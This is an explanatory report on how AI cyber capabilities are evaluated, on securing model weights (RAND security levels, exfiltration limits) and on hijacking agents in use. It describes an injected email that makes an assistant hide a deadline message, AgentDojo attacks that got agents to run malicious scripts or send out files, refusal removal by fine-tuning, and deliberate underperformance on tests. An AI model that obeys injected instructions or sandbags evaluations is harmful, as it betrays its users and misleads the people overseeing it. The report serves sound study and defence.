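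By May 2025 the AI Security Institute had built more than 80 automated cyber evaluations, covering areas such as finding vulnerabilities, gathering intelligence on a target and developing malware. They get harder in stages, up to roughly the level of a cybersecurity expert. The institute also rates the difficulty of each task in its set of self-contained exercises by how many hours an expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of these tasks and relied on specialists' estimates for the rest.

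The scale is least reliable for the longest tasks. In May 2026, AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, with few human timings for them, and the longest was 12 hours. Human working time is also an inexact measure of how difficult a task is for a model, since models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that take people all day.

### Automated tests, experts and simulated networks

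In an automated test, software gives the model tools, a prompt and some help recovering from errors, and the model then tries to solve a capture-the-flag task on its own. For open-ended questions, another language model grades the response against a marking scheme written by specialists, and the institute calibrates those grades against human grades. Testers can cover many skills this way, repeat each attempt and compare models.

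AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. A high score can mislead because the model may have seen published solutions during training, and because the task reveals that there is something to find, which a real attacker often doesn't know. Low scores can also mislead, since a model that is poor at one kind of hacking may be much better at another.

The institute therefore planned its testing in three tiers. The first consists of quick automated tests. If they suggest a worrying improvement, testers move to the second tier and spend another week or two adapting prompts and tools to the model, with help from some experts. A large jump in ability leads to the third tier, which is full expert testing and sometimes a study with human participants. This saves time, but a model that is wrongly judged harmless in the first tier never reaches the others. The institute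 acknowledged that it did not know how often that would happen.

Expert probing addresses part of this problem. Teams of cybersecurity and AI specialists work with the model as a skilled attacker might, either on the fixed steps of a scenario or towards a broad goal. They look for the most the model can do and the least human help it needs to finish a task. The results depend on the testers' skill. The experts also usually try each scenario only once, which makes it hard to separate the model's ability from luck.

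Cyber ranges test whether a model can combine its skills to carry out an attack. The institute's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, that would take a human expert about 20 hours. An agent that got each step right 95 per cent of the time and couldn't recover from a mistake would finish the whole attack with probability 0.95<sup>32</sup>, or about 19 per cent. Real agents can retry, but high scores on separate skills still don't guarantee a successful attack.

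The ranges are still easier than most real targets. The model starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) concludes that success on the ranges cannot establish whether a model could attack a well-defended system. Failure can be just as hard to interpret. Mythos Preview did not complete a range built around industrial equipment because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test provided little evidence about its ability to attack the equipment.

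### Novices with and without a model

None of these tests measures what a model adds to a person's abilities. For that, researchers need a comparison group. They give some participants a model, give the others only existing tools such as web search, and calculate the uplift:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

In the British taskforce's first attempt to measure what models can do for attackers, in 2023, specialists at Trail of Bits divided a cyberattack into small tasks and compared models' performance on each with that of experts. They concluded that models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. The AI Safety Institute acknowledged that this conclusion rested on expert judgement, not on a comparison with people working without a model.

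The institute later commissioned a proper trial from RAND, an American research organisation, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, divided about equally between a group with AI and a group without, attempted three chains of hacking tasks. Most differences between the groups in completing whole chains were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, novices with AI did 18 percentage points better than novices without it, while the difference among people with technical skills was 5 points. AI helped most at the start, where it seemed to give novices enough knowledge or motivation to continue.

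These results are weak evidence that the models were harmless. Almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI, so those chains could not show much difference between the two groups. The models also refused requests from half of the people who had AI, so the trial measured the models with their safeguards on.

The larger problem was that, for a novice with an agent, the trial's results were already out of date when they appeared. The participants had used models as chatbots. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, published in June 2026, four weeks after the trial, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to an agent that could run commands itself. With simple prompts and very little human oversight, it solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

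A better design would also test the model by itself. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a trial with 40 penetration testers, people who break into systems with the owner's permission. The researchers paired them by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair access to a model. They also ran the model alone against the same network with the same testing budget. Including the model-only test shows whether the person adds anything to the model, which now matters as much as whether the model helps the person.

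### Elicitation and computing power

Every step so far assumes that the tests show the model's full ability. Elicitation is the effort to bring out that ability after training. Testers try better prompts, connect the model to tools, generate several answers and keep the best, or have copies of the model criticise each other's work. They may also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, such techniques can improve results as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation.

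A model that refuses to hack may still be capable of it. The institute therefore considers it important for evaluators to have a version trained to be helpful without refusing, and to be able to turn safeguards off, according to *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. How much effort testers should put into drawing out a model's abilities depends on which attackers they are worried about. A disgruntled employee will probably type a few questions into a chatbot, while a hostile state can build its own tools and train the model on secret data. Testers will overestimate the model's abilities if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they use for the final score, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

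Computing power mattered more than evaluators had assumed. They usually limit how many tokens, or short pieces of text, an agent can process in one attempt. Older models soon got stuck, so a higher limit mostly wasted money. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular found that models released around November 2025 could benefit from 10 to 50 times the usual limit. More tokens let an agent explore, notice a mistake and try something else. Agents solved about 8 per cent of the institute's tasks in that study only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

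The success rate *S* rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget *B*:

*S* ≈ *a* + *b* log<sub>2</sub> *B*

Each doubling of the token budget adds about the same amount, *b*, to the success rate. An increase from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million is a little over four doublings. If the pattern continued, a further improvement of the same size would take a budget of one billion tokens.

An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so ten attempts at each of 80 tasks would cost only around $8,000. A criminal would care more about the cost per success, which Irregular proposed as a measure. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $20 each and two succeed, each success costs $100, which a criminal could easily recover by emptying a bank account.

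A low token limit understates what models can do, especially on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to *t*<sup>0.7</sup> to *t*<sup>1.0</sup>, where *t* is the time a skilled person would take. A task ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens, and a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. For the leading models of mid-2026, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task they could complete 80 per cent of the time from about 2 hours to 14. It also made the estimated trend over the preceding year about 60 per cent steeper. A score is only a lower bound if performance is still rising when the tokens run out.

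AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit to compare models over time because, without it, the newest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a maximum task length. That is sensible for tracking progress, but a minister who wants to know what an attacker could do tomorrow needs the figure from the test with the more generous limit.

### An argument from inability

Test scores alone don't justify releasing a model. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue from test results to a conclusion about cyber risk. The UK institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, produced the template together. It covers inability arguments, in which the developer claims that a model couldn't do the dangerous task even without safeguards.

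Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from earlier, wants to release Lark. Its top claim is that Lark poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The definition of acceptable risk has to come from outside the argument because it depends partly on Lark's benefits. Larkfield splits the claim into one about conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and one about novel attacks. It can test for conventional attacks, but for novel ones it has to promise to monitor what happens after release, revise the argument if the threat changes, and take Lark offline in an emergency.

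Larkfield then divides conventional attacks into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target, and tests at least the easiest ones. If Lark can't help with those, it probably can't help with anything harder. In the template's main example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. Larkfield claims that Lark can't make this person as good at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure as a cybersecurity apprentice with one to three years' experience. To support this, Larkfield uses two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them, and shows that the non-expert scores below the apprentice even with Lark's help.

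Each link needs its own evidence. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence.

| Claim | Evidence Larkfield could offer | Possible defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| Novel attacks will not cause unacceptable harm | Monitoring, a revision procedure, an emergency shutdown procedure | Harm spreads before Larkfield reacts; Larkfield loses money by withdrawing Lark and hesitates |
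| The scenarios include the easiest dangerous ones | Outside threat research, advice from experts | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
| Failing the tasks means failing in reality | Trials with people of different skill levels, expert estimates | Testers choose tasks that Lark does badly; separate scores miss how skills combine |
| The tests brought out Lark's full ability | Records of elicitation, fine-tuning results, independent review | Attackers have better data or techniques; Lark deliberately underperforms |

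The core inference is that Lark can't provide the dangerous help, because it falls short of the score it would reach if it could. Easy tests are an advantage here, since a model that fails to take over an undefended network will very likely fail against a defended one. But success on an undefended network leaves it unclear whether the model could take over a defended one, so the institute's tests are better at ruling out danger than at proving it.

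The argument no longer holds once Lark's help raises the non-expert's score to the apprentice's. Larkfield then loses this reason for calling Lark safe, though Lark hasn't been proven dangerous. It would have to argue that its safeguards will stop misuse, or that Lark can do harm but reliably won't. The leading models have probably passed this point. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the average success rate on apprentice-level tasks at just over 10 per cent in early 2024 and 50 per cent by late 2025. By April 2026, the best model was solving most expert-level tasks. The example argument lasted about a year and a half. Developers can still use the same structure for harder scenarios, such as a single-handed attack on a well-defended target, but they need tests that include defenders.

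### Defenders and early access

The main objection to testing what models can do for attackers is that it doesn't show how defenders will fare. If a model helps criminals find flaws twice as fast and helps software companies fix them three times as fast, a hospital that uses the software may end up safer. The institute recognised the problem in February 2024, when it called the relative progress of attack and defence a key open question.

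*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Potter, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tried to compare what AI does for attackers and defenders. It examined 34 sets of tests and 183 publications and found that AI was already in wide use for some attacks, especially those that deceive people, but did much less for defence. It found no tests of installing fixes on working systems and no research on using AI to do it. The experts surveyed expected the balance to favour attackers by 31.7 per cent within two years, 12.8 per cent within five and 0.46 per cent within ten. Each question was answered by at most 46 people, recruited through professional contacts, so the figures are too rough to justify the decimals. The experts' general expectation, that attackers gain first and defenders catch up, is more useful.

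The objection is right that a hacking score should not be read as a forecast of damage. It is a weaker argument against measuring, because defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. Penetration testers, for example, look for the same weaknesses that attackers do. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for security mistakes in their own cloud systems. Testing how well models can attack also shows defenders which weaknesses a model is likely to find first. Companies have used the institute's results to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

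Measuring a model before release also helps defenders, because developers can't reserve a dangerous ability for them without knowing it exists. Other developers will probably match that ability before long, so restricting the model only delays attackers. If trusted defenders get access first, they can find and repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable. The AI Security Institute lists such "differential access" among the measures it studies, and in May 2026 it described a "critical window" for building resilience.

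The head start helps only if it is longer than the time it takes to find a flaw, write a fix and install it. AI is speeding up the search for flaws much more clearly than the installation of fixes. A cloud company that can update its servers overnight would gain a great deal from three months' notice, but a hospital whose scanner runs on software its manufacturer has abandoned would gain very little, and might be worse off if word of the flaw got out. Early access is still worth having, though the case for it is much stronger for large software suppliers than for the organisations that use their products.

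Better tests could settle some of this. In April 2026 AISI announced plans for ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions, and for tracking how AI-assisted attacks perform on real systems. Sperisen and colleagues also want tests with active defenders, but warn that these cost much more to build and that the results will depend on the defenders' skill.

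## The case for protecting model weights

Tests of what a model can do for attackers are useful mainly because the developer can act on the results. The invented company Larkfield, for example, can add a filter to its model, Lark, turn away suspicious customers or withdraw the model. These measures work only while Lark runs on machines that Larkfield controls, and Larkfield can't get a stolen copy back. Supporters of weight protection want it to come first because a single theft would defeat every other measure.

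*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) did the most to turn this worry into a technical programme. A thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model. The architecture is the arrangement of the model's layers, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, whereas training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

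A stolen model's refusal training offers little protection. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) notes that researchers have removed refusals with relatively few fine-tuning examples and left the model's abilities intact. Unlike a jailbreak, fine-tuning of this kind produces a permanently unrestricted model that the thief can pass on.

Stealing a model's weights defeats the safety measures that depend on its developer, but not those that other organizations have taken. A hospital that has fixed the security flaws in its servers is just as well protected after the theft as before. The harm also depends largely on who the thief is. A government that steals a model for its own researchers may guard the copy as closely as the developer did, while a criminal who posts it online gives it to everybody. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the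 most capable of its time, and arguably two: a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. In both cases, the weights seem to have come from people who had received a copy legitimately.

RAND also had a practical reason to focus on weights. An engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it, and much training data comes from public sources. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which makes them easier to monitor. Most people who use the model never need to read the whole file, so defenders can restrict access to it.

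### Attack routes and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal the weights. Most are familiar from ordinary cybersecurity, such as exploiting outdated software, tricking an employee out of a password or finding a forgotten copy on a badly protected server. An attacker could also avoid hacking altogether by bribing an engineer, getting an accomplice hired or breaking into the building. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of the computer it plugs into. Protecting one route does not close the others, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its model if a cleaner copies the weights onto a portable drive.

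For each route, the experts scored how likely each of five classes of attacker would be to succeed against an average technology company. RAND then defined five security levels (SLs), one for each class. It assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the route the measure blocks.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
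| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor sign-in, access logs, prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights on servers only, strong encryption, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | A few central copies, software that prevents users from copying weights, two independent layers of defence |
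| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storage, formally verified hardware, eight independent layers |

A layer counts as independent only if it would still hold if all the others failed. The number of independent layers rises steeply because a capable state may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found, and could get through several layers at once.

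The biggest change for employees comes at SL3. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the largest remaining risks for a company at that level. At SL3, no more than 100 people may run their own code on the weights, and only through a channel that limits what comes out. At most 50 may work with the weights directly, in a room cut off from outside networks, and at most 20 may make copies. Some experts wanted to reduce the number of people with any access to the low tens, while others thought cuts on that scale unnecessary or unworkable.

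RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Some of the work, such as rethinking how to build data centres, would take years. This is a strong argument for starting early, because a company that waits until its tests show that a model would be dangerous in a hostile state's hands will be too late to protect that model from the state.

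The security levels are less well established than their numbering suggests. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on the top two levels ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop everyone to believing that no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND describes its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Better evidence is hard to get because many state operations never become public. The levels are useful as a shared vocabulary, but a company that has implemented every SL4 measure hasn't shown that it could withstand the attacks SL4 is meant to stop.

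It is also hard to tell which level companies have reached. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, but stressed that no public source gives this information. The SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the top level into a standard that companies could adopt, according to the newsletter article *Securing AI from exfiltration*.

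RAND has since extended the levels to a company's know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes 44 ways to obtain the techniques behind better models. These techniques are valuable because they halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They are also harder to guard than weights, because an idea can get out through a conversation at a conference. The company's best defence is to make sure that few employees know the whole idea.

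A rival state that learns Larkfield's methods could train its own Lark, given enough chips and data, and would then also know how to build the next model. A criminal gang lacks the chips to do this. Protecting weights first therefore helps most against thieves who could run a model but not train one. It mainly delays a leading state, unless the company also protects its methods.

### How long it takes to copy a model

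Large files take time to move, and several of RAND's measures exploit this. An invented example shows how much time a defender might gain. Suppose Lark has a trillion parameters, here the same thing as weights, and Larkfield stores each in one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. An intruder with a connection of 100 megabits a second needs

8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits ÷ 10<sup>8</sup> bits per second = 80,000 seconds,

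or about 22 hours. The theft could begin on a Saturday morning and be over before anyone came to work on Monday. If Larkfield limits all outgoing traffic to 10 gigabytes a day, the same copy takes 100 days, which gives the security team over three months to notice.

But the thief may not need the whole file. RAND warns that models still perform decently with only four bits per weight, which would halve the size of Lark. Many large models also consist of "experts", parts that specialise in different inputs, and RAND thinks that even a quarter of such a model might have dangerous abilities. A quarter of Lark at four bits per weight is 125 gigabytes. For this invented model, the table applies the 10-gigabyte cap and three limits that RAND suggests.

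| Limit on outgoing data | Full copy (1,000 GB) | Four-bit copy (500 GB) | Quarter of the four-bit copy (125 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 11 hours | 3 hours |
| 10 GB a day | 100 days | 50 days | 12.5 days |
| 50 GB a month (SL5, isolated network) | 20 months | 10 months | 2.5 months |
| 5% of the weights a year (SL4) | 20 years | 10 years | 2.5 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour (SL3, one server) | 285 years | 143 years | 36 years |

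RAND recommends assuming that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of the file. A cap fixed in gigabytes also protects small models less than large ones, so the method could stop working if much smaller models became dangerous. The SL5 limit looks loose beside the SL4 one, but it comes with other controls, such as requiring several people to approve anything that leaves the isolated network.

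Accomplices also shorten the time needed to steal a model. As one option at SL3, RAND suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need more than 80 years to remove all of Lark. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or about ten weeks for the 125-gigabyte version. The quota works only if someone also watches for many accounts reaching their limits at the same time.

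A cap on outgoing network traffic doesn't stop a thief who carries out a drive, or an employee who redirects an authorised copy on its way to a new data centre. It can't prevent distillation either, because distillation uses Lark's answers, which are far smaller than its weights.

RAND's experts argued heatedly over such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. Both sides seem to have a point. A cap on the channel that researchers use would disrupt little work, because few of them need to take out gigabytes of results. But at SL4 RAND wants the limit to cover every connection, including the one to customers. If each customer receives 2,000 words a day, about 12 kilobytes, a yearly limit of 5 per cent of Lark's size would allow only about 11,000 customers at each protected site. A popular service would need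 thousands of sites or a much looser limit. RAND acknowledges that the right threshold needs more research.

### The British research programme

In January 2026 the British government asked industry and academia how to make AI infrastructure more secure. *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) announced a joint research programme of the UK institute, its parent department and the NCSC, covering theft, tampering, breaches of customers' data, and damage by autonomous agents. The government listed eight areas it might explore and asked respondents about the costs, but gave no cost estimates of its own.

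Cross-domain solutions are devices that sit between two networks and pass only approved kinds of data. Suppose an intruder has entered Larkfield's office network through a phishing email and wants to reach the servers that hold Lark. The device would let questions in and text out, and block everything else. The government wants to adapt this technology to AI without losing performance, which is difficult because the device must check every byte. RAND's SL4 version uses special hardware that can't run arbitrary code. This removes most of what an attacker could exploit, but also much of the flexibility engineers rely on.

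An attacker might instead alter a server's software so that it copies the weights while appearing to work normally. Trusted computing makes this easier to detect. As the server starts, each layer of software takes a digital fingerprint of the next, and a chip signs the results. Another machine checks them against an approved list before treating the server as trusted. This signed evidence is called attestation. Most of the work is upkeep, since every legitimate update changes the fingerprints. Gekker and colleagues also report that different makers' hardware has no common standard. Attestation shows only that the approved software is running, so an attacker can still exploit a flaw in that software.

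Digital rights management protects the file itself. Film companies encrypt their films so that only approved players can show them, and Larkfield could encrypt Lark so that only approved servers can run it. A thief who had the file but not the key could not use it. The same techniques can confirm that a server is running the approved weights and not a version with a backdoor. Larkfield would have to protect the keys as carefully as it now protects the weights. Its researchers would also lose some popular tools for finding faults in a model or studying how it works, because these tools need to read all the weights. Determined people do break such controls. RAND's examples include enthusiasts who opened the chips of arcade machines to get around copy protection.

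Encrypted model weights have to be decrypted before a chip can calculate with them. An attacker who controls the host computer, such as a dishonest administrator at a cloud company, could then read them from memory. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights in a part of the processor that the rest of the computer can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw this as the next step, although in 2024 the versions for AI chips did not yet protect against physical attacks. An attacker may also be able to infer secrets through side channels, such as a chip's timing or electromagnetic emissions. Confidential computing also keeps out Larkfield's own staff, so they will find it harder to investigate a fault or a break-in.

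Advanced cryptography might remove the need to trust the chip. With homomorphic encryption, a computer performs calculations on data it can't read and returns an encrypted answer that only the owner can decrypt, so a dishonest administrator would see nothing useful. But these methods multiply the amount of computation, and a large model already needs a great deal. The government asks about them only "where applicable", which seems right because in the near future they are more likely to protect small, sensitive pieces of data than a whole frontier model.

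A large model runs on many chips connected by very fast links called interconnects. An intruder who takes over one server may be able to use these links to reach the others, or to move the weights to a machine with an outside connection. Companies usually monitor interconnects less closely than connections to the outside world. Huge amounts of data constantly move between the chips, so a theft could look like ordinary work. Checking all of this data would slow the model down or require special equipment, while checking only samples is easier but could miss a thief who takes the weights slowly.

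Telemetry, the records that machines send about their own activity, helps defenders find intruders who have already got in. RAND notes that the most persistent attackers usually go undiscovered for years. Combined records from chips, storage and software might show that a server has been reading the weights at an odd time. Larkfield would need enough storage for the records and enough analysts to tell an attack from a botched update. The records could also be worth stealing, because they could contain customers' questions. Wider use of confidential computing reduces what Larkfield's monitoring team can see.

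The last area, defence against adversarial machine learning, deals with attackers who have an ordinary account. Researchers have recovered part of a commercial model's weights from its answers to carefully chosen questions. Larkfield could limit the number of questions per account, add a little random noise or stop reporting how probable each word was. RAND estimated that even at 100 tokens a second, extracting all the weights would probably take months. But these measures would take some useful features away from honest customers, and a heavy user can look much like someone stealing the weights. Distillation is harder to stop because it needs only the model's answers, which Larkfield sells. Gekker and colleagues call it an open problem, even for a model locked inside special hardware.

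The eight areas cover technology much better than people. None concerns vetting staff or resisting bribery, although RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Some of the technical measures would limit what a disloyal employee could take, but the programme would leave much of the insider risk to the companies.

The call closed on 28 February 2026. The government said that it might publish a short summary of the responses and would use them to plan pilots in a controlled environment. It does not appear to have published a summary or any pilot results. HackerOne (*Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information*, 2026), the security company CrowdStrike (2026) and an industry body, the Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), have released their submissions. All three have a commercial or professional interest in what the government decides to support, so controlled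 trials would be stronger evidence than their opinions. So far the programme is better evidence of which problems the government considers unsolved than of progress on them.

### American guidance and European duties

The American institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), which reached a second public draft in January 2025, includes managing the risk of model theft among its objectives. It advises developers to consider who might steal a model and how much harm could follow, and to have adequate protection ready before they build a model that would be dangerous if stolen. The timing is the most useful part of this advice, because a thief can take a model months before its release. But the guidance is voluntary, and the 2023 executive order's requirement to report on weight security has ended.

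The European Union is stricter. Its code of practice gives companies a way to show that they meet the AI Act's duty to protect the riskiest models. A company that signs must set a security goal that specifies which attackers its protections should stop, including insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any others the company expects. The company then chooses measures to meet the goal and maintains them until it publishes or securely deletes the weights. The code lists measures such as encrypting the weights and keeping a register of every device that stores them, but a company may use alternatives that achieve the same purpose.

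Every signatory must consider roughly the same attackers as RAND's SL3. Protection against states depends on whether a company expects them to attack, and companies have a financial reason not to expect this. The code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exemption makes sense if theft matters only for the abilities it adds to those already available. Because open-weight models exist, the same argument can be made about weight protection in general.

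### Where experts ranked weight protection

In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues, who mostly work at RAND and Irregular, published the broadest attempt so far to set priorities for the whole field. They invited 30 experts to interviews, spoke to five, and then drew up a preliminary list of 60 projects. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added to the list and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted existing work on each. In the end they compared 68 projects.

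They converted the ratings of 1 to 5 into –10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, so a top rating counted for ten times as much as the next one down. They then calculated cost-effectiveness as

*C* = *I* ÷ (*E* × (*N* + 1)),

where *I* is average importance, *E* is average effort and *N* is the number of existing efforts. The formula treats a new project as one more equal contributor, so in a field with nine existing projects it gets credit for a tenth of the value.

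| Project | Importance score | Cost-effectiveness score |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Secure weight module | 35.54 | 0.03 |
| Standards for top-tier attack tests on AI companies | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Public collection of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

Deterring other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI, for example by threatening sanctions, ranked first for importance. Confidential computing ranked fourth. The secure weight module, a proposed tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside, ranked eighth. Confidential computing scored lowest for cost-effectiveness among the 20 projects with published scores, and the module, which is probably several years from production, scored only slightly higher. The public collection of resources ranked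 first for cost-effectiveness, mostly because it would be easy to build and hardly anyone was working on it.

The exact order of the projects means very little. With 14 participants at most, one person changing a 4 to a 5 would raise a project's average by at least 6.4 points, which is more than the gap between first and fourth place. The low cost-effectiveness scores suggest that one more ordinary project on confidential computing would add little, since the work is hard and others are already doing it. They don't show that an institute with unusual access or expertise would be wasting its time.

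Sella Nevo of RAND and Dan Lahav of Irregular helped write both the agenda and RAND's earlier work, so the agenda does not independently confirm that work. Irregular sells security testing to AI companies and could profit from several of the recommendations, as the agenda discloses. RAND asked outside reviewers to check for bias, but they can't correct for who came to the workshop.

Gekker and colleagues conclude in the agenda that no commercial service can fully imitate an attack by a leading state, and that government teams with real intelligence could test AI companies better. This conclusion is more persuasive because it doesn't serve Irregular's commercial interests. It also answers the doubt about whether protecting weights is a job for a government institute. The UK institute can't install security measures in Larkfield's data centre, but it could work with the NCSC to test them if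 Larkfield agreed.

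## The case for securing models in use

On a third view, most of the harm from AI will come through systems that companies have already deployed. Guarding a model's weights does little for the people who use the model every day. An institute should therefore test whether a model's safeguards stop customers from misusing it, and whether outsiders can turn an agent against its user.

The case for securing models in use starts from how widely people use them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which 88 per cent of organisations used AI in at least one business function and 62 per cent were experimenting with agents. AISI has found that people increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes jobs such as transferring assets. These findings show exposure but do not measure how often attackers succeed or how much they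 take, so the claim that most harm will come from attacks on models in use is still a forecast.

The American government gives a more commercial reason. Officials at the US centre warned in their *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) that insecure agents might endanger public safety, "undermine consumer confidence, and curb adoption of the latest AI innovations". Slow adoption would in turn make the country less competitive economically. They also mentioned future risks to critical infrastructure and the possibility of someone using a compromised agent to develop weapons. The trade publication MeriTalk connected the request to the Trump administration's effort to move NIST from evaluating existential risks towards standards and measurement. This work probably has broader support than most AI safety research, because an official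 who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe can still want American firms to trust the agents they buy.

### An assistant that reads email

Suppose Ana, a lawyer, asks an assistant built on a language model whether anything in her inbox is urgent. The assistant opens her recent messages. One looks like an advertisement but contains text telling AI assistants to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant does both and summarizes the other messages, so Ana misses the deadline and doesn't know why.

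Dziemian and colleagues used a very similar scenario. They stress the concealment because most people see only an agent's final answer, and few will read a long log of its actions. If Ana's assistant can also send email, an attacker could have it forward her files or write convincing fraudulent messages to her colleagues.

Lark can't reliably tell the advertisement from Ana's request because both reach it through the same channel, as with the building firm's invoices, and it calculates each next word from its whole input. The US centre's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* presents this as the latest form of an old security problem, in which a system fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Programmers dealt with it in databases by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs what a visitor types into a form. That solution is hard to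 apply to a language model, which reads the data and works out what to do in the same calculation.

Larkfield can put labels around the emails and train Lark to give the developer's instructions priority. This helps, but Lark learns the priority from examples as a tendency, which an unusual message may overcome. Attackers can also imitate the labels. Larkfield can't train Lark to ignore every instruction in an email either, since Ana may well want it to book a meeting that a client requested. Whether Lark should follow an instruction depends on what Ana wants, and Lark often can't tell that from the email's wording.

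### From 11 to 81 per cent

The US centre published its first hijacking experiments in January 2025. Its staff used AgentDojo, an open test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich, which simulates an office, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, a user gives an agent a legitimate task, and the agent encounters data containing a hostile instruction while working on it. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to hijacking.

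The strongest attack already in the framework worked 11 per cent of the time. The centre's staff and testers from the UK institute then wrote new attacks for this model, the best of which worked 81 per cent of the time. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and measured them on the rest, so the result doesn't just reflect attacks fitted to the test. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which the testers had not used while writing them.

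Both measurements used the same model, and only the attackers' effort changed. A low score on a fixed set of attacks may therefore mean that a model is secure, or only that its developer has seen the attacks before. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now two years old, so the 81 per cent figure cannot be used to judge current products, but testing with a fixed set of attacks still has this limitation.

The centre also added more serious hostile tasks, such as running a program from an untrusted address or sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and often got the agent to do them. In one set of five tasks, the average success rate was 57 per cent, but rates differed widely between tasks. The set included sending a harmless email and downloading and running a malicious script. The script task often succeeded and could enable many further attacks.

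Then the staff tried each attack 25 times, because a model can respond differently to the same input. The average rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *p* were 0.57 for every task, the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts would be practically 100 per cent. The measured figure was lower, at 80 per cent, because the chance varied between tasks. Some hijacks will almost certainly work if the attacker keeps trying, while others hardly ever work. Four tasks where the attack always succeeds and one where it never does would give the same average. Someone deciding what to let an agent do needs the success rate for each dangerous action, after as many attempts as an attacker could make.

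### A competition against 13 models

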